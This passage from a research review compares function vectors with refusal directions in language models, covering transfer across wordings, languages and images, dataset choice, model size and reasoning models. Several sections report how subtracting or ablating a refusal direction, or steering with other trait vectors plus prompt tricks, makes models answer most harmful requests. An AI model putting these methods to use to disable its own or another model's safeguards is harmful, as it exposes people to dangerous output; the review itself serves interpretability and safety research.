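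The vectors were not sums over selected heads. Nadaf averaged the last-token activation over 15 prompts with five demonstrations each, and subtracted the average for the same 15 inputs without demonstrations:

v = mean of h with demonstrations − mean of h without demonstrations

This is a difference in means, so it resembles the refusal direction more than Todd and colleagues' function vectors do. These are some of the results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B:

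| Task | No vector | Same template | Other templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 8% | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| Object to color | 3% | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| Word to capital letters | 7% | 41.3% | 34.8% |
| Antonyms | 46% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Plurals | 45% | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Past tense | 50% | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| English to Spanish | 56% | 83.3% | 65.6% |

The first column matters because every template names its task, so the model can sometimes complete it without a vector. Given "The plural of {X} is", it succeeds nearly half the time. The translation vector keeps only about a third of the 27-point gain it gives in its own template, although its 65.6% accuracy looks fairly robust. The capital-city result is much more convincing, since the vector raises accuracy from 8% to 63% in wordings it didn't come from. All these figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best combination of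 layer and strength.

Template style had no detectable effect on transfer. Vectors transferred between templates of the same style, such as two questions, did no better than those transferred from a question to something that looks like computer code. A vector's success in other templates instead tracked its success in its own, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93. Some vectors worked poorly even in their own templates. The antonym vector from "{X} has the opposite meaning of" reached 10% there, while the one from "Given the word {X}, the antonym is" reached 92%.

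The cosine between two vectors barely helped predict transfer. The task alone explained 40 to 58% of the variance in accuracy, depending on the model, and adding the cosine explained at most 1.1 percentage points more. Nadaf also measured how much of the variation among a task's eight vectors lay along a single axis. The share was highest for spelling a word backwards, at 80%, but those vectors mostly failed. The share for naming an object's color was 42%, and those vectors reached between 36% and 72% accuracy.

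One reason may be that the vectors don't contain the answers. When Nadaf converted them into probabilities over the vocabulary, even vectors with more than 90% accuracy favored meaningless fragments such as "deo" and "aber". The later layers have to turn the vector into an answer, and much of the difference between two vectors may not affect that answer.

Nadaf's results are compatible with Opiełka and colleagues' finding. Nadaf changed the wording of the prompts but always asked for a word, and subtracted a baseline from prompts in the same template, which removes much of the format from the vector. Opiełka and colleagues changed the kind of answer and didn't subtract a baseline. A function vector for antonyms is thus fairly stable when the wording of the request changes, but much less stable when the form of the answer changes.

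### The refusal direction in other languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 languages, including German, Thai and Yoruba. They used Arditi and colleagues' method to compute a refusal direction for each language. At the layer and token that gave the best vector, the directions were roughly parallel across languages, with consistently high cosine similarities.

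The method makes this result more likely in two ways. The harmful and harmless requests are in the same language, so subtracting one average from the other removes most of what is specific to that language. The activations also come from the template's closing tokens, which are the same for English and Thai requests, so some of the similarity may come from those tokens.

The vectors also transferred between languages. When the researchers added the English direction to Gemma 2 9B, the share of harmful requests that the model answered fell to 0% in most languages. In Yoruba it fell from 58% to 28%. Vectors from German and Thai had similar effects. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the share also came close to zero in most languages.

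The zeros for Gemma are mostly small improvements, because without any vector it already answered fewer than 8% of harmful requests in every language except Yoruba. Llama had more room to improve, since it answered 25% in Japanese and 29% in Korean. The figures also cover only harmful requests. Adding a refusal direction usually makes a model refuse harmless requests too, so the effect that transfers across languages may well be blanket refusal.

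The language results don't show whether the refusal direction works just by making certain English words more likely. Wang and colleagues translated the replies into English before classifying them, so the counts don't distinguish a refusal in Thai from a switch to English. If the models refused in fluent Thai, the English vector must do more than make "I'm sorry" more likely.

How well the models separate harmful requests from harmless ones varies more between languages. The researchers scored this separation, with higher scores for tighter and more distinct groups. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.24 in Thai. The direction may therefore still work in other languages while the process that normally activates it weakens, which would explain why a model with a working refusal direction still answers a quarter of harmful requests in Japanese. However, the score is a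 poor guide to safety. Llama scored higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, although it answered 83% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and less than 4% in German.

Multiple-choice questions seem to have a similar effect. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, found that chat models almost never refuse hazardous questions in multiple-choice form, including ones they usually refuse in open-ended form. In Llama 3.1 8B, the multiple-choice versions also produced activations that pointed less toward refusal, but the evidence for Qwen3 8B was weak. These results concern how strongly a prompt activates the refusal direction, so they don't show whether a direction computed from multiple-choice prompts would point a different way, as happens with function vectors.

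### From text to images

Some chat models also accept images, which they convert into vectors that the language model processes along with the words. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) computed refusal directions from text alone and tested them on five such models by asking each to describe safe and unsafe images.

The main obstacle was that images of any kind moved the activations along the refusal direction. A method that pushed the model toward refusal whenever an activation lay on the refusal side therefore made Molmo2 refuse 97.1% of the unsafe images and 99.2% of the safe ones.

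The researchers fixed this with pictures of random colors, which contain nothing safe or unsafe. They subtracted the average activation for these pictures before checking which side an image was on. Suppose a safe image lies at 6 along the refusal direction, an unsafe one at 8 and the colored pictures at 7. After the subtraction, the safe image is at −1 and the unsafe one at +1. The method then adds the refusal direction only if the number is positive. It also adjusts the strength to each input and chooses the layer mainly from text examples. The table shows how often the models refused:

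| Model | Unsafe images, before → after | Safe images, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% |

Unlike the refusals from a plain injection, these are conditional, but the experimenters supply the condition. They measure where each image lies along the direction before deciding whether to add the direction. The text direction is therefore used both to recognize unsafe images and to cause refusal, and the table doesn't show how well it would work for either purpose alone.

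The method also worked on videos, but better in some models than others. When unsafe videos came with harmless-sounding prompts, refusals rose from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL. The method can also make a model less accurate. Qwen3.5's accuracy on a general test of questions about images fell from 50.8% to 38.2%.

With images, as with multiple-choice prompts, a large component from the format makes a smaller one that matters hard to detect. In the image models, subtracting an estimate of the format component makes the smaller one detectable. The same method might work for function vectors. Subtracting each format's average vector for all seven concepts from its antonym vector would leave what is specific to antonyms, and the two antonym vectors might then be much more alike.

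### Which examples, and which token

Joad and colleagues computed each refusal direction from only 32 prompts of each kind, so sampling noise may have lowered the cosines between the directions, which were 0.4 to 0.6. By the earlier formula, noise alone could lower the cosine between two identical directions to 0.5 if each computed vector had a cosine of about 0.71 with the vector that unlimited prompts would give. But noise wouldn't explain why the safety directions were more similar to one another than to the rest.

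The source of the examples matters more than chance differences between samples. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) computed refusal vectors from seven safety datasets, each time with 128 requests that call for refusal and 128 that call for an answer. They tested the vectors on Llama 3.1 8B and on Tülu 3 8B, a chat model with public training data. They measured steerability, the share of prompts on which a vector can reverse the model's response at some strength. This measure gives equal weight to making the model refuse harmless requests and making it answer harmful ones.

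Steerability ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 in Tülu and from 0.67 to 0.96 in Llama, depending on the dataset. When the researchers pooled the datasets and drew ten random subsets of the same size, steerability varied only from 0.95 to 0.98 in Tülu and from 0.93 to 0.97 in Llama. The measure probably understates the differences between datasets, since a weak vector needs to succeed at only one of many strengths.

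Three of the datasets were part of Tülu's training data, and on average they gave better vectors than the other four. They also did so in Llama, which as far as anyone knows was never trained on them. In one dataset, the examples that Tülu's developers had left out of training worked as well (0.93) as those they had used (0.92). The advantage therefore seems to come more from the quality of the examples than from the model having seen them.

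Choosing examples in a biased way can weaken the vector far more than choosing them at random. Bodin and colleagues also ranked the pooled examples by how likely they were to have been training data, using several scores based on the probabilities that a model gives to the answers. When they built a vector from the 128 examples of each kind that ranked highest on one of these scores, steerability in Llama fell to 0.49. That vector made Llama refuse only 27% of ordinary Alpaca requests, compared with 94% for the vector from the whole pool. The researchers suggest that such a selection leaves too little difference between the refusal examples and the others.

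The point at which the experimenter saves the activation matters too. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which studies steering vectors in general and not refusal in particular, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) kept the examples the same and varied the prompt around them. Some prompts already contained an answer such as "A" or "Yes", and others stopped just before it. The cosines between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. They were at least 0.25 among prompts with an answer and at least 0.32 among prompts without one, so all the values below 0.25 came from comparing one group with the other. The researchers' explanation is that choosing an answer requires a different computation from continuing after it.

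By that reasoning, we should expect a low cosine between the refusal direction, which comes from just before a reply, and Hazra and colleagues' safety vector, which comes from the end of a reply. Braun and colleagues found no type of prompt that consistently gave the best vectors. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that vectors from different types of prompt tend to succeed and fail on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8 for many types. Nadaf found something close to this for ordinary tasks, where the task mattered much more than the angle.

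### Comparing the two on each kind of stability

The refusal direction seems to work across languages more easily than function vectors do, which would be a difference between refusal and ordinary tasks. But much of this could come from how researchers make the vectors. They subtract out the language when they make the refusal direction, but Opiełka and colleagues' function vectors don't have it subtracted out. Nadaf's vectors do involve a subtraction, but nobody tested them on prompts in another language. The behaviors also differ, since a refusal means much the same in any language, while the opposite of "salty" is a different word in French.

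A fairer test would take the average activation on intact French prompts, subtract the average on French prompts with shuffled answers, and inject the difference into English prompts. If the model still answered in French, the missing subtraction would not explain it, and the contrast with refusal would be more likely to be real.

| Kind of stability | Function vectors | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
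| Angle: other wordings | One axis covers 42 to 80% of the variation, depending on the task | No comparable figure |
| Angle: open-ended and multiple choice | Nearly perpendicular | No comparable figure |
| Angle: other languages | No comparable figure | Roughly parallel |
| Transfer: other wordings or test sets | Capital cities: 66.5% in the same template, 63.2% in others | Steerability of 0.67 to 0.99, depending on the source of the examples |
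| Transfer: other formats | Gain of 0.23 from multiple choice to English, 0.02 in reverse | No comparable figure |
| Transfer: other languages | Gain of 0.41 from French to English, 0.22 in reverse | With the English vector, Gemma 2 9B answers no harmful requests in most languages |
| Transfer: text to images | No comparable figure | Works in five models after a correction for images |
| Sampling noise | No comparable figure | Steerability of 0.95 to 0.98 in Tülu and 0.93 to 0.97 in Llama across ten random samples |

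## Stability across model sizes and model types

Most of the evidence so far comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A vector that works in them could fail in a larger model because the larger model represents tasks or refusal differently. It could also fail because the experimenter added too little of it or added it at the wrong layer, and such a failure would not show how the model represents either one.

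### Function-vector heads as models grow

An older explanation attributes in-context learning to induction heads, which copy repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier and the current token is "A", an induction head attends to the earlier "B" and makes "B" more likely to come next. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

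Yin and Steinhardt gave every attention head a function-vector score and an induction score. The first measured the head's causal effect on tasks, as in Todd and colleagues' method. The second measured how well the head found the right earlier token in a repeated random sequence. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. But heads that ranked high on one score usually ranked fairly high on the other, so removing induction heads also removes some of the function-vector mechanism. To separate the two, Yin and Steinhardt removed heads of each kind while keeping the top 2% of the other kind, then measured accuracy with ten demonstrations on 19 tasks.

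In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered it substantially more, and the difference between the effects of removing the two kinds of head grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

Larger models depend more on function-vector heads, at least up to 7 billion parameters, but the causal scores of individual heads show no clear trend with size, and Llama 2 7B has some of the lowest. One possible reason for this difference is that Yin and Steinhardt removed the same percentage of heads from each model. Two percent is one of the 48 heads in the smallest model and about 20 of the 1,024 in Llama 2 7B. A large model may spread a task over many heads that each have little effect alone.

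They also followed seven models through training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but the reverse never happened. Accuracy with demonstrations began to rise when induction heads appeared, so these models could learn something from a prompt before they had strong function-vector heads.

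All of this happened while the models were learning to predict text. If chat models develop in the same way, they already have function-vector heads when refusal training begins, and that training could use them. No published study appears to have tested whether it does.

### The same method in 36 models

Da Silva and colleagues tried function vectors and task vectors on 11 simple tasks in up to 36 models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. For each pairing of a model with a task, they compared the vector's best accuracy with the accuracy from five demonstrations. The table gives the share of pairings in which the vector recovered more than half, or more than 90%, of that accuracy:

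| Vector | More than half | More than 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, usual settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% |

The "best settings" came from a search over the layer, the number of heads and the vector's strength. Keeping the best of many combinations on only 50 test items inflates the result. Even so, the search more than doubled the share of pairings above 90%, so poor settings caused many of the apparent failures.

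Size seemed to help task vectors, which worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Function vectors showed almost no pattern across models. In Mistral 7B, the capital-city vector did little until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. Earlier, refusal seemed to involve much of a model, while ordinary tasks seemed to need only a few heads. The Mistral result weakens that contrast, because it shows that some ordinary tasks in some models are just as spread out.

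On average, function vectors worked better in chat models than in base models, while task vectors worked worse. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, chat training raised the accuracy of Nadaf's difference-in-means vectors by 21 percentage points in Llama, 9 in Gemma and 7 in Mistral.

Differences between families can be larger than any of these. When the task was to name a word's category, Nadaf's vectors were 9% accurate in base Llama 3.1 8B and 90% accurate in base Gemma 2 9B. Refusal vectors also differed widely between families in Wu and colleagues' tests. A fair test of the effect of size therefore has to compare models from the same family.

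### A refusal vector at three sizes

In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared models within one family, the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each harmful request in their data had two answers to choose from, one that refuses and one that helps. They subtracted the activations for the helpful answer from those for the refusal, averaged the differences, and added the result at every token, in one layer at a time. They then measured how much this changed the model's probability of choosing the refusal.

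The vector worked best about 40% of the way up all three models, but its effect shrank with size. Ali and colleagues fitted this curve, where x is the number of parameters in billions:

peak effect = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

The formula gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model. A curve with three adjustable numbers can pass through almost any three points, so the formula can't be relied on for other sizes. Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models overwhelm the vector's effect because they do more computation after it.

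A more mundane possibility is that the larger models had less room to improve. Adding 1 to the log odds raises a 70% refusal rate to 86%, but a 95% rate only to 98%. At all three sizes, the vector had a bigger effect when reversed to push the models toward helping, as we'd expect of models that already choose the refusal most of the time.

The other is dose. Before a layer reads an activation h, it rescales it to a standard length, so what matters is how long the added vector is compared with the activation:

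relative strength = α|v| / |h|

Suppose the vector v has a length of 5 and is perpendicular to the activation h. Adding v turns the activation by 27 degrees if h has a length of 10, but by only 7 degrees if h has a length of 40. Ali and colleagues used a single strength throughout and didn't adjust it to the length of each model's activations. A weak effect in their comparison could therefore mean either that the model resists the vector or that the vector was too small relative to the model's activations.

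### Larger models need a larger dose

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, tested difference-in-means vectors at different strengths on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3 8B and 70B. The vectors were for personality traits and safety-related traits such as honesty and power seeking, but not for refusal. In the 8B model, they had the intended effect at strengths up to about 2 and backfired beyond that, while in the 70B model they worked up to about 6. The peak effect was the same in both models, and the larger model's curve looked like the smaller one's stretched over a wider range of strengths.

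If the stretch is threefold, the 70B model at strength 1 should respond like the 8B model at strength ⅓, which for small doses means roughly a third of the effect. Ali and colleagues' curve gives 0.08 at 70B and 0.21 at 7B, a ratio of 0.38. The match may be a coincidence, since the two comparisons use different behaviors and different generations of Llama, and the low value for the 13B model doesn't fit a gradual change. Still, dose could account for most of the weakening in Llama 2.

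Arditi and colleagues' results for Llama 3, one family among their 13 models, also support this. They left the difference-in-means vectors at their natural length, yet the vectors induced refusal far more strongly in the 8B model than in the 70B model. Scaling a vector to the model's own activations may therefore not be enough, and researchers should compare how the effect changes across a range of vector strengths.

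The same caution applies within a single model. The refusal directions of Joad and colleagues looked nearly interchangeable at the one steering strength used for their main results, but less so at moderate strengths.

Choosing a layer is less of a problem if experimenters compare relative depth. The best layers in Hao and colleagues' experiments were 15 of 32 and 29 of 80, or 47% and 36% of the way up, both close to the 40% in Llama 2. Using layer 15 in both models would have put the vector less than a fifth of the way up the larger one.

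Hao and colleagues also conclude that steering damages larger models less, because the 70B model's answers stayed coherent at higher strengths. But Llama 3 70B itself judged the coherence. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, vectors made from 89 examples lowered the 70B model's score by about 8% at strength 2 and raised the 8B model's by about 4%. On open-ended questions like those real users ask, the vectors made no obvious difference at either size, so results from multiple-choice tests may not apply to ordinary use.

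### Side effects on safety

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* seems to report the opposite trend, with effects that grow with size. The researchers took vectors for traits other than refusal, such as flattery and openness, and measured how much they changed the attack success rate. They used harmful requests in three forms: plain, with an instruction to open the reply with a sentence of agreement, and with an instruction to avoid typical refusal phrases. The table shows the average change in either direction, in percentage points, for four sizes of Qwen2.5:

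| Model | Plain | Told to open with agreement | Told to avoid refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| 14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| 32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

The effect does not grow with model size for plain requests, which are the closest match to Ali and colleagues' test. With the added instructions, the effect is much larger in the 14B model than in the 3B model, but between 14B and 32B it falls in one column and rises slightly in the other. The larger models had lower attack success rates before steering. If the added instructions already worked nearly every time on the 3B model, the vectors could change little there.

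The claim about size rests partly on a different number, the change in attack success rate for each unit of cosine similarity between a vector and the refusal direction. With the instruction to open with agreement, this number is slightly larger at 32B than at 14B, even though the average effect is more than a third smaller. Vector length may be responsible. A vector v with multiplier m moves the activation along the refusal direction r by this amount:

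shift = m × |v| × cos(v, r)

The researchers used the same multipliers in every model and divided by the cosine but not by the length. If the vectors are longer in larger models, the result rises even if those models are no more sensitive to refusal. The researchers also used different layers, from 63% to 75% of the way up the Qwen models.

They also removed the part of each vector that lies along the refusal direction, the test suggested earlier for separating refusal from tone. Averaged over the three forms of request, this reduced the vectors' effect on safety by 11% in the 3B model, 20% in the 7B and 14B models, and 19% in the 32B model. So about a fifth of the effect depends directly on the refusal direction in the three larger models, and that share barely changes with size. The rest may come from other directions, or from later layers that rebuild the refusal component.

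Together, these experiments don't show that steering vectors get stronger or weaker as models grow. The clearest difference is that the larger Llama models need a higher steering strength. No study has repeated the comparison for refusal with whole strength curves, or for both function vectors and refusal vectors in the same model family.

### Models that think before they answer

An ordinary chat model has to decide whether to refuse by the time it writes the first words of its reply, but a reasoning model writes out its thinking first, so it can decide later. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four reasoning models. Three are distilled, meaning they learned by imitating a larger model's output. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, learned through reinforcement learning, including training to reason about written safety policies.

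In one experiment, a model wrote its thinking five separate times for each of about 2,400 prompts, then gave five answers for each version. Each answer was scored from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. Scores varied less among answers that shared the same thinking than among answers that didn't. The average standard deviation fell from 0.21 to 0.11 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and from 0.045 to 0.003 in GPT-OSS-20B. The thinking therefore influenced whether the models complied, and in GPT-OSS-20B it nearly fixed the outcome.

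Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 prompts per model on which different versions of the thinking had led to different outcomes. They cut the thinking off after each sentence and let the model finish it ten times. In the distilled Llama model, the first sentence often determined the outcome. The model usually refused if its thinking opened by noting that a user was asking for something, and usually complied if it opened by taking up the task. The same openings had similar effects in another model distilled from the same teacher. In GPT-OSS, the outcome was determined gradually over the course of the thinking.

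They also computed refusal directions, from activations at the end of the prompt and from activations during the thinking. The two were generally not very similar. The table shows the share of 487 test prompts that each model refused after they removed one direction or the other:

| Model | Nothing removed | End-of-prompt direction removed | Thinking direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
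| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

A direction from the end of the prompt therefore still strongly affects refusal, but removing it has more side effects than in ordinary chat models. On a smaller set of prompts, removing it from GPT-OSS left 40% of the outputs unfinished, and some of these were stuck in loops or gibberish. Removing the thinking direction typically lowered scores on reasoning tests by 5 to 30%.

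In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), adding a refusal direction taken from near the end of the prompt also made the reasoning model Qwen3-14B refuse nearly all harmless requests, answering only about 1% of them.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the effect of the activations from that of the written thinking. They took 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B always refused and subtracted an end-of-prompt refusal direction while varying the thinking:

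| Direction subtracted during the answer | Thinking | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| No | Rewritten under steering | 48% |
| Yes | Rewritten under steering | 94% |

If the two changes acted independently, the model would answer about 68% of the requests when both were applied, since 1 − 0.61 × 0.52 = 0.68. It actually answered 94%. So for many requests, the model answered only when both the activations and the thinking had changed, because either one left unchanged was enough to maintain the refusal.

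This 94% is hard to reconcile with Yamaguchi and colleagues' results for the same model. On 24 prompts that all four of their models reliably refused, removing the end-of-prompt direction gave an average compliance score of only 0.29. The results may differ because the two teams built their vectors from different comparisons. Yang and colleagues compared refused harmful requests with harmless ones, so their direction includes harm. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared refused prompts with answered ones from the same safety collections, which should remove much of the harm from their direction. Subtracting harm could make a request seem innocent while the model is still thinking, which would lead it toward an answer. But the two teams also intervened and scored answers differently, so this is only a guess.

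Written thinking makes refusal more like in-context learning because it is text in the model's context, as demonstrations are. Rewriting the thinking changed 48% of the outcomes, even with no vector applied during the answer. However, the thinking gives reasons for one response to one request, whereas demonstrations give examples.

### The largest and newest models

Researchers have tested function vectors in models with up to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 70B in Opiełka and colleagues' work on formats, and refusal directions in models with up to 72 billion. The largest reasoning model covered here has 20 billion. Researchers usually test newer models only at small sizes, such as Qwen3.5 9B in the work on images. In their October 2026 study of refusal on orders, Wang and colleagues took their vectors from models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and used a newer 27-billion-parameter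 model only to judge the replies.

None of these experiments covers the leading closed models. Injecting a vector requires access to a model's activations, which outside researchers don't have. Yang and colleagues add that companies don't show the thinking of closed models unaltered. Outside researchers therefore don't know whether a single direction controls refusal in those models, how strong a vector would have to be, or how much depends on the thinking.

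GPT-OSS-20B may be the best available hint about closed models like OpenAI's o3, because OpenAI trained it with related techniques. Its refusals developed gradually, unlike those of the distilled Llama model. Yamaguchi and colleagues warn that findings from distilled models may not transfer to models trained in other ways. However, GPT-OSS is also larger, so training may not be the only reason for the difference.

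Outsiders can still study in-context learning of refusal in closed models, because Dai and Patel's experiments with mixed demonstrations need only prompts and replies. Repeating them on a closed model, where its developer permits such tests, would show which rule the model learns from the examples, but not whether a vector represents that rule.
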